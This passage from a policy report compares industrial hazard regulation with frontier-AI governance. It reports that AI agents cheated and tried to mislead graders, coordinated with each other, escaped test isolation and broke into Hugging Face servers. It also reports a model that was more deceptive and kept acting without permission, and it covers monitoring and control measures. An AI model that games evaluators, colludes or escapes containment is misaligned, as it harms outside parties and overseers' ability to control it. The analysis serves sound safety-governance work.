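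The hazard-specific rules also differ greatly from one another. OSHA's standard has few fixed limits, no approval before startup and audits by the employer, so in several rows it is closer to ISO 45001 than to a reactor licence. The number of facilities partly explains this. The United States has about 100 power reactors, while *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) puts the number of facilities under the OSHA standard at more than 25,000. OSHA would need more than 50,000 inspectors to post two at each facility, as the NRC does.

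### Three ways of joining the layers

In the American nuclear supply chain, the buyer combines the generic management system with nuclear-specific rules by writing the nuclear controls missing from ISO 9001 into an ISO 9001 supplier's purchase order. With ISO 19443, a standards committee instead decides once what all nuclear suppliers should add to ISO 9001.

Unlike generic management standards, GSR Part 2, Seveso III and the OSHA standard start from the hazard and include a management system in the rules for controlling it, so the company doesn't choose what the system is for. Where a state has made these duties law, it can also enforce them against a company whose customers don't care about them.

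Joining the layers by contract or sector standard works for parts because the buyer of an emergency valve wants it to open and can refuse to pay for one that doesn't. People who live beside a refinery may never buy anything from it, and its customers have little reason to write the neighbours' safety into a contract. Of the three arrangements, only a legal duty reliably covers these neighbours.

A company can use all three arrangements at once. For example, a reactor owner outside the United States might run its plant under national rules based on GSR Part 2, buy pumps from a firm certified to ISO 19443, and add its own controls when it orders from a supplier certified only to ISO 9001.

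### Why regulators order firms to plan

Laws about explosions and radiation contain a lot about training, audits and documents. This may seem odd, since regulators who know the hazard could simply say what equipment to install.

Coglianese and Lazer explain this by the stage at which a regulator intervenes. A regulator can order particular equipment or steps, such as a relief valve of a given size. It can set a required result, such as a maximum chlorine concentration at the fence, and let the firm choose the method. Or it can order the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and, usually, carry it out. They call this last approach management-based regulation, and the OSHA standard is one of their main examples.

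Requiring specific equipment works well when plants are alike and their technology changes slowly, since one design will then suit most of them. Requiring a result works when the regulator can measure it cheaply. Refineries meet neither condition. Their processes differ, and an unsafe refinery can go a year without an explosion through luck. Requiring the firm to plan is then often the best option left, because its engineers know the plant better than any official does.

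Defenders of generic standards make the same argument about engineers, and they are right about the knowledge. The difficulty is that a firm may not want to know. To adapt an example from Coglianese and Lazer, suppose a study of the plant has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a change that would save $1 million. On average the study is worth $100,000, so if it costs $50,000 the firm will do it without any rule. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the study reveals a hazard that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix:

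0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 − $50,000 = −$150,000

The firm now expects to lose $150,000 by looking. It will look only if the expected penalty for not looking (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is larger than that.

Firms are not fined for failing to follow a voluntary standard. Coglianese and Lazer place ISO 14001 among the arrangements suited to cases where firms already benefit from planning and acting on their plans. Losing its certificate would harm a firm, but that happens only if an auditor notices that a study is missing.

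Requiring firms to plan can achieve a lot when the planned changes save them money. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less. It doesn't require them to carry out the plans, but about 80 per cent of surveyed facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects. A firm that uses less solvent spends less on it, whereas installing a bigger relief valve saves no money until the valve has to open.

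The Transportation Research Board reached a similar view of planning rules, though not independently, since Coglianese sat on its committee. The committee adds that fixed limits are useful too, because engineers thoroughly understand some causes of disaster and a regulator can block those with a specific rule. Other disasters result from combinations of small faults peculiar to one plant, which nobody can list fully in advance, and planning rules are meant to cover that remaining risk.

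American offshore drilling shows the risk of relying too much on fixed rules. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, federal rules for the industry were largely narrow technical requirements, which critics later said had encouraged operators to work through a checklist. About six months after the explosion, the government completed a rule, first proposed in 2006, that required operators to run a safety and environmental management system. This supports the case for general management systems, but the government made this one compulsory and directed it at the hazards of drilling.

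Evidence that such planning rules reduce harm is thin. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40 per cent fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997. About half of that period came before OSHA adopted its standard in 1992, although the Transportation Research Board describes it as roughly the decade after adoption. The board's committee knew of only one study that could support a causal claim, Lori Bennear's comparison of more than 30,000 American factories. In states that required pollution planning, factories cut their toxic emissions by about 30 per cent relative to factories elsewhere. After six years the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

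### What a planning rule demands of inspectors

Inspectors can check a fixed limit by comparing a measurement with it, but when they check a plan, they have to notice any hazards it leaves out.

The US Department of Agriculture learned how hard this is after 1996, when it began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse how their products could become contaminated. It already had inspectors at every plant. But Coglianese and Lazer report that when it reviewed 47 plants in detail in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The 47 were less than 1 per cent of all plants and may not be typical. The inspectors on site could judge whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was good. Frequent visits to Rouen did not lead anyone to correct the hazard study there either.

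Britain's and Norway's offshore regulators dealt with the problem by replacing checklist inspectors with engineers who could challenge an operator's analysis. The burden of proof is on the operator, which has to make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its installation is safe enough to run. But these regulators oversee far fewer operators than their American counterparts, and the Transportation Research Board thinks copying them would be impractical for the United States.

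American pipeline inspection shows the effect of scarce expertise. Federal inspectors of the large gas transmission lines have a 132-page manual and check, for instance, whether the operator considered threats that act together. State inspectors of local gas networks have an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of which they answer yes or no. One question is whether the operator has "demonstrated an understanding of its system". An inspector in a hurry could tick the box for that question, which an engineer could spend a week investigating.

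Strict enforcement has a drawback too. If a regulator punishes a firm for missing its own targets, the firm may set easier ones next time, or leave out a hazard that is expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to spot. The firm should write the plan because it knows its own operations best, but that knowledge also helps it hide problems. A fixed limit helps because the firm can't negotiate it. US food regulators do something similar when they test meat for salmonella as well as reading the plans.

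### The costs of two layers

Duplicate audits are probably the easiest burden to reduce. The engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes' *Lessons Learned from Implementing ISO 9001/19443* (2024) lists Appendix B, NQA-1, ISO 9001 and ISO 19443, and a supplier with customers in several countries may have to deal with all four. Much of the evidence overlaps, as *ISO 9000 and 10CFR50, appendix B* found for two of them, and one programme can already satisfy both OSHA and the EPA. When two auditors check the same calibration records in the same month, it is usually because their employers haven't agreed to share results. They could share them without weakening either rule.

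The loss of suppliers is harder to fix. *ISO 9000 and the nuclear industry*, a 1993 conference paper, reported that more and more suppliers lacked an Appendix B programme. The complaint is more than thirty years old, which makes it more credible that a separate nuclear programme drives firms away, and also shows that American reactor operators have long managed with fewer Appendix B suppliers than they would like.

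Planning is a greater burden for small firms than for large ones. According to the Transportation Research Board, large pipeline companies tend to favour rules that let them design their own programmes, while small ones often prefer detailed instructions because they have no risk analysts. A firm with twelve employees might find it much easier to follow a rule about the size of its relief valve than to meet a duty to manage risk systematically. Advocates of replacing fixed rules with general management duties sometimes assume that every firm would welcome the freedom.

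Paperwork can also do harm beyond its cost. The Transportation Research Board warns that planning can turn into "empty paperwork exercises", and the length of Rouen's hazard study probably helped to hide its omissions. Fixed rules can hinder safety too, if they forbid a better precaution that the firm finds through its own planning.

These costs explain few of the failures in the four cases. The closest link is in the American reactors, if the Nuclear Energy Institute is right that the shortage of nuclear suppliers pushes plants towards dedication, which buyers then do badly. At Texas City the company had both a general system and a hazard-specific programme, and managers neglected the findings of both. At Le Creusot the records were false. Dropping one set of requirements would have corrected neither problem, and adding a third set would probably not have helped much.

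The plants more often lacked an outsider who understood the hazard, inspected the plant itself and had the power to require changes. Companies and regulators could therefore cut a good deal of overlap in training records, document control and internal audits without losing much safety, especially if they spent some of the savings on inspectors with engineering knowledge. By that reasoning, the graded approach in the NRC's proposed Appendix T is a better way to save money than its provision for less federal oversight of suppliers.

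## The two kinds of rule at frontier AI developers in 2026

Frontier AI developers have had their own general management standard since ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The rules aimed at severe hazards come partly from the developers and partly from legislators. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, so both kinds of rule can now be compared against at least one serious failure.

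### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC (2023) wrote the standard for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. A bank that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the model behind it apply the same clauses, which follow the common structure of ISO's management standards.

Top management must adopt an AI policy. The organisation must then assess its AI risks and decide how to treat them. It must also carry out impact assessments, which ISO/IEC define as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. ISO 9001 has no close equivalent. A developer that carries out an impact assessment properly has to consider people who never bought its product, such as the owner of a website that an AI agent might damage.

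Annex A lists controls for organisations to choose from. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* counts 38 of them under nine objectives, which cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and third parties. An organisation may leave out a control it doesn't need, or add its own, if it records its reasons in a statement of applicability. The consultancy EY is therefore putting it a little too strongly when it describes them as controls that organisations "will need to comply with".

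Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model can break into computers. Its staff might list the risk that the model attacks a real system instead of the practice target, and estimate its likelihood and harm using criteria the company chose. They would then select controls, such as a network with no route to the internet, and put somebody in charge of them. This is much better than having no process, but a team that judged the risk negligible could record that judgement, add no controls, and still have followed the procedure. An auditor might ask for the team's reasons, but the standard contains no figure to compare with the team's estimate.

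ISO/IEC 42001 has no list of dangerous capabilities, no test score at which stricter controls begin, and no point at which work must stop. (Every organisation does have to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, because ISO puts that sentence in all its management standards.)

These omissions follow from ISO's ban on test methods and performance levels for products. An AI developer's product is its model, so a committee that wrote a maximum score on a hacking test into the standard would probably violate the ban.

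### Who is certified, and for what

Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Meta and xAI are not on her list, but she doesn't present it as complete.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits the certifier, Schellman, so the certificate has the main safeguard that ISO's system offers. Later that year, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, their requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of a "comprehensive framework" for managing risk, but the announcement doesn't state the scope. Anthropic's help centre lists the standard in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. The Cloud Security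 Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certification but doesn't give a scope either.

OpenAI is more definite about the scope of its management system but less consistent about its certificate. OpenAI's undated page *Security & privacy* claims an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models" and displays a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified". But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows customers which products each audit covers, has no column for the standard, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not this one. The standard may be missing because both of those pages are mainly about security and privacy. OpenAI very probably holds the certificate, but a customer who wants to know exactly what it covers has to ask the company.

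Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Security Copilot and the models the company sells through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its open-source Granite models.

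Companies that state the scope of their certificates mostly list things that customers can use. This makes commercial sense, because customers ask for the certificates. Nobody outside the company buys an unreleased research model, so the company has little commercial reason to have an auditor examine how it tests one.

### Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The framework covers much of what the generic standard leaves out, but the company that has to follow it also writes it.

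The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It set two thresholds for each. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. For example, a model that could automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets counted as High. OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards in place before deploying a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

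OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and decides whether to stop.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks of Anthropic's models. It also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

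The world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, but OSHA would not accept that reasoning from a refinery with a faulty tower. The episode also shows how little a voluntary limit binds a company. Anthropic could remove the pledge when it came to think it unwise, whereas a refinery cannot amend the process safety standard.

### The EU AI Act and the state laws

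The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission when its model qualifies. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

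The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous. If a developer fails in its duties, the Commission can fine it, require it to reduce a risk, or make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

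California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are aimed at severe AI hazards. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, to publish a safety framework and follow it, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must state the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, meaning a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state can penalise a developer for not following its framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds.

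| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Who judges whether a model meets it | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody; the company sets its own risk criteria | The company, with an auditor checking the process | The company |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders, on internal advice | OpenAI |
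| EU AI Act | The EU for training computation; the company for particular capabilities | The Commission for systemic risk; the company for capabilities, subject to enforcement | The company; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | The state for computation and revenue; the company for capabilities | The company | The company; the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

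The two laws resemble the OSHA process safety standard more than reactor licensing. Legislators set a threshold quantity at which the law applies to a company, and the company then analyses its own hazards. No official has to approve a training run or a test before it begins.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Both ran as agents, meaning they could operate a computer and work through a task without help. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

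The isolation failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of them had already cheated to get the answer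 they needed, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

### What was missing or weak

OpenAI's trigger for stricter controls, one of the six functions in the industrial comparison, was in the wrong place. OpenAI applied its fullest set of safeguards to its products. The versions customers use have filters against dangerous hacking requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and in some cases a second model that reviews risky actions. Research tests often ran without these safeguards. OpenAI later found that a product's normal instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

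OpenAI had to turn some safeguards off to learn what the models could do without restraint, but this is a reason for stronger containment around the test. An internal prototype with its safeguards off needs at least as much protection around it as a finished product, and rules that apply only once a product is released to customers don't provide it. OpenAI now applies additional controls to high-risk research. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools.

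The hazard analysis was too narrow. OpenAI had designed the controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and did not expect agents on separate tasks to cooperate. It also gave persistent agents tasks that may have had no solution, a possibility that the test's creators had raised. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). A hazard and operability study uses guide words such as "no" and "more", which might well have led a team to ask what an agent does when a task has no answer and the agent has more time to look for one.

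OpenAI also concluded that its security controls should have been more independent of one another. Reactor designers apply the same principle when they reject two pumps that share a valve. OpenAI's new design for high-risk work puts two separate layers of network isolation around each test, so that one failure should not defeat both.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. Staff evidently could have stopped a test, but the alert did not oblige them to. Under the new procedure, OpenAI expects the teams that receive a severe alert to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This comes close to a fixed limit and follows the IAEA's advice to establish that an action is safe before proceeding. But OpenAI wrote the rule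 and can relax it, and the word "expects" allows some discretion.

Change control failed most clearly when the hacking tests restarted. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access again. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response had not understood that agents in separate tests were communicating, or why this mattered. OSHA's pre-startup review would be a useful model because it checks whether the plant is ready to run, not only whether the broken part has been repaired.

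The model had also become better at getting round its restrictions. Unlike the chlorine firm's installation of a faster pump, this change would not appear on a change form, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to make it. During training in May and June, some agents found unauthorised ways to communicate and reach the internet, and the training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during the run. A developer can manage this kind of change only by testing the model repeatedly while it trains, which OpenAI has promised to do, with clear thresholds for stepping in.

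OpenAI was clearly able to stop the work once it understood what had happened. It began shutting down the tests after an alert on 19 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since let staff who receive severe alerts end an experiment, and it is building tools to halt whole classes of test at once. It is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

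Outsiders had much less power over these tests. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably didn't cover the research model, and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act in July. SB 53 does cover internal use, because a large developer's framework must address the catastrophic risks that use creates. But under that law a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer are also reportable. OpenAI found that agents had tried to mislead the automatic graders, so it is debatable whether that category applied.

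Inspection failed first inside OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who led the response in July had not heard about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

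OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company is judging the system on an incident it has already studied closely, and the next incident may differ.

OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This leaves out the observation in May, the advice of 27 June and most of the decisions that led to the restart. OpenAI is reviewing those processes itself. By contrast, after the Texas City explosion, the CSB could spend two years investigating why BP's managers had ignored warnings, and BP had no power to limit the investigation to the week of the explosion. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response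 Failure* (2026) reports that experts at IANS, a security advisory firm, still want to know what standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt.

Supporters of generic standards can point to this case. One team noticed a problem, another dealt with a later symptom, and nobody connected the two. ISO/IEC 42001 has clauses on communication, corrective action and removing the causes of a fault. If OpenAI had applied them to the observation in May, it would have had to record the observation, look for the cause and check that the remedy worked. That could have done more to prevent the break-in than another capability threshold, but only if OpenAI's management system covered the place where the tests ran.

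### Whether a certificate covered the tests

OpenAI's published wording doesn't settle whether its ISO/IEC 42001 system covers the test runs. The company says the system covers consumer and business "products and models", in its role as "AI producer and AI provider". The standard's list of AI producers includes testers and evaluators, so tests of a model that OpenAI sells, such as the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, could well fall within the scope. But the research model, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, drove most of the attack and is hard to describe as a consumer or business model.

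OpenAI's certificates for information security and privacy cover the systems behind named products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface. They don't mention the research infrastructure, where the isolation failed, so a customer couldn't have learned anything about the tests from them.

If the AI certificate covered the tests, an auditor might still have missed the problem, since even OpenAI's response leaders did not recognize the significance of the messages between agents. If it did not cover the tests, the certificate is no evidence of how well ISO/IEC 42001 works in such a case. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the certificate's scope statement and saying whether it includes evaluations of internal models.

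## Whether the industrial arrangement suits frontier AI

The argument for giving frontier AI developers the same two layers as a refinery has four premises:

1. Frontier AI could seriously harm people who have no dealings with the developer.
2. A generic management system doesn't reliably make a company find and control its worst hazard.
3. Hazard-specific rules do this better, at least when a competent outsider enforces them.
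4. Frontier AI is enough like a refinery or a reactor for such rules to work there too.

If all four are true, developers should work under hazard-specific rules as well as a generic standard.

The July break-in partly supports the premise about outsiders, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. But the damage was modest, so the claim of severe harm is still a forecast, though one the developers themselves make. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than lose human control by building it (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). If a chemical company's directors wrote this about their product, regulators would soon inspect the company.

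The accidents at Texas City and Rouen are good evidence that a generic management system is not enough, but weaker evidence that hazard-specific rules do better, since both sites had those too. The case for hazard-specific rules rests more on engineering arguments and on particular successes, such as the removal of the gas tanks at Rouen before the fire. It also depends heavily on having a competent outsider.

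The most doubtful premise is that AI resembles the older industries. A regulator can write a rule about relief valves because engineers know what bursts a tank, can measure the pressure and can calculate how large the valve must be. AI researchers have only parts of the equivalent knowledge about AI. But a government could adopt the arrangement without copying the text of the OSHA standard. It would need to provide for the six functions in the industrial comparison, and some of these may suit AI even if others do not.

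### Proposals that borrow from other industries

The most detailed attempt to apply industrial practice to frontier AI is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI. The paper criticises developers' safety frameworks for ignoring the literature on risk management. It finds no well-defined level of acceptable risk in them, little quantitative assessment and no systematic search for risks.

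Their remedy starts with a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. One of their examples is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. Each threshold on the risk indicator has a matching threshold on the control indicator.

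Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for an attack on a power grid. At a certain test score, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed without safeguards, which is one success a year. If the tolerance is one success in 100 years, the safeguards must stop 99 per cent of attempts. If a better model would succeed in one attempt in 100, they must stop 99.9 per cent:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.01 successes a year

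An engineer sizes a relief valve for the worst fire in much the same way. Campos and colleagues say the developer should pause development if it can't reach the required level of control. They also say it should do most of the analysis before the final training run, when a delay costs less.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. A chemist can look up the vapour pressure of chlorine, but there is no equivalent reference for how many criminals will try to attack a power grid. Campos and colleagues propose surveying experts and backing their estimates with measurements where possible. This is better than leaving the estimates unstated, but a precise threshold derived from an expert's guess is no more certain than the guess.

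They also think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. American aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No AI developer had set an explicit tolerance when they wrote, so each set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards.

A second proposal, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), is a memo from Oxford's AI governance initiative that compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. It finds that the companies' frameworks name particular dangers and the capability levels at which staff must act, but often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is or how a test result relates to the likelihood or severity of harm. The standards require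 such explanations, a systematic search for risks and adequate resources, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind.

This is close to the division of work in a chemical plant, except that the AI companies set their own thresholds, whereas a legislature sets Seveso's. The memo recommends standards that combine the two kinds of document, which would improve the companies' reasoning but would still leave the decision to them. It also leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard covers how an organisation runs its processes overall, so its comparison doesn't show how much a certified management system would add.

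*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses ISO's vocabulary but defines risk treatment more narrowly. Under ISO's general risk standard, a firm can "treat" a risk by accepting it or transferring it to somebody else. The survey counts only measures that make harm less likely or less severe. The chlorine firm could treat its risk under the general standard by insuring its tank, but the town would be no safer.

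OpenAI already combines the layers on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the Californian and European rules, and it lists ISO 42001 among the standards that informed it. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and some internal uses where a model might get round oversight.

### Safety cases

Several researchers want AI developers to write safety cases, as British offshore operators must. A safety case has an advantage over a checklist here because the developer has to propose and defend a precaution, so the regulator doesn't need to know the right one in advance.

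*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies three obstacles to using safety cases. The methods are at an early stage, nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and developers and regulators lack the capacity to review the arguments. Money and practice would solve only the problems of early methods and limited review capacity. How to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems is a research problem, and a law requiring a convincing safety argument can't produce the missing method.

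*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent to be honest through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its work, and would continue training it during use to keep it honest. The sketch sets out the assumptions and further research this approach would need. It is therefore closer to a research plan than to the safety report of a working plant, though a regulator could learn a lot from seeing which assumptions have no evidence yet.

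Anthropic published its own safety case sketches in 2024. It aimed for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, and it expected a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages.

Long safety cases have caused trouble in the nuclear industry. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (nuclear-news, 2026) reprints an article by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation on the findings of a government taskforce. The taskforce found that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, and that the whole system involved more process than the risks warranted. A missing scenario could be as easy to overlook in a long AI safety case as it was in the hazard study at Rouen.

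*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment, so an AI safety case also has to cover training and testing.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever scores well is strengthened. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover training but not internal or external deployment. They include reviews of training data, tamper-proof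 records of what agents do, repeated attacks on the company's own containment, and live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the list just names precautions, which is a fair criticism because good precautions may still not be enough together. A chlorine firm could list its valve, scrubber and alarms without calculating whether the scrubber can absorb what the valve releases.

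Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Either OpenAI made quick progress or it now uses the term more loosely. An outsider would have to read one of the cases to know which. In the North Sea an official reads the safety case, whereas at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision and a board committee oversees the process.

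### Management of change for a further round of training

Suppose a developer wants to put a deployed model through another round of reinforcement learning so that it can work on a programming task for a whole day without help. Under the OSHA standard, a refinery would have to review a comparable change before making it, unless it was replacing a part in kind.

Hardly any new training would qualify for that exemption. An engineer can check a new pump against its specification, but nobody can write such a specification for billions of numerical weights. A sensible rule would therefore cover any change to the weights. It would also cover changes that leave the weights alone but affect what the model can do, such as access to a web browser, a longer working time, a weaker filter, or permission for many copies to work together. Moving the same model to identical computers could count as a replacement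 in kind.

This would cover many small updates, so the depth of the review would have to vary. It should depend more on what the training rewards and what the model will be allowed to access than on the amount of new training. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations and the new round takes 10^24, the total rises by only about 3 per cent, but the new round might teach the model to work around restrictions.

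Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and each of ten updates lowers that figure by one percentage point. Each version looks almost as safe as the one before, but the last accepts 11 per cent of dangerous requests, up from 1 per cent. Reviewers should compare each version with the last one that had a full review.

OSHA's five questions carry over fairly well:

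| What the OSHA review considers | The chlorine firm's faster pump | A further round of training |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | The flow the firm needs, and why | Which tasks the model will practise, and how the grader scores them |
| Effect on safety | Whether the relief valve is still large enough | Whether the old test results and the safeguards based on them still hold |
| Procedures | New filling instructions | New limits on tools, monitoring and internal access |
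| Duration | Trial or permanent | How long the run lasts, and how long staff keep the old version ready |
| Authorisation | A named engineer or manager | Named people in research and safety |

The question about safety is much harder for the developer than for an engineer, who can calculate the pump's effect before buying it. A developer discovers most of the effect of training only by training. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, learned to reach the internet during a run. A single review before training is therefore not enough.

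The developer would need at least three reviews. Before the run, staff would examine the tasks, the grader and the containment. During the run, they would test intermediate versions and stop if a result crossed a preset limit. Before release, they would repeat the full set of tests, much like a pre-startup review. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes tests during training, before deployment and after deployment as typical, so developers would find much of this familiar.

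GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the last review is useful. OpenAI had planned it as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. In internal tests, the new model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. OpenAI dropped the release. An ordinary product review might have focused mainly on whether the new version was more useful.

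OpenAI's September guidelines also partly settle who signs off, requiring approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff also record dissent in pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the signatories, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

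The people who sign off on a model's release all work for the company that wants to release it, so at least one of them should be outside the chain responsible for the release date. They should also have seen the test results themselves. At Texas City, a supervisor initialled checks that technicians had not finished, and another signature would have added little protection.

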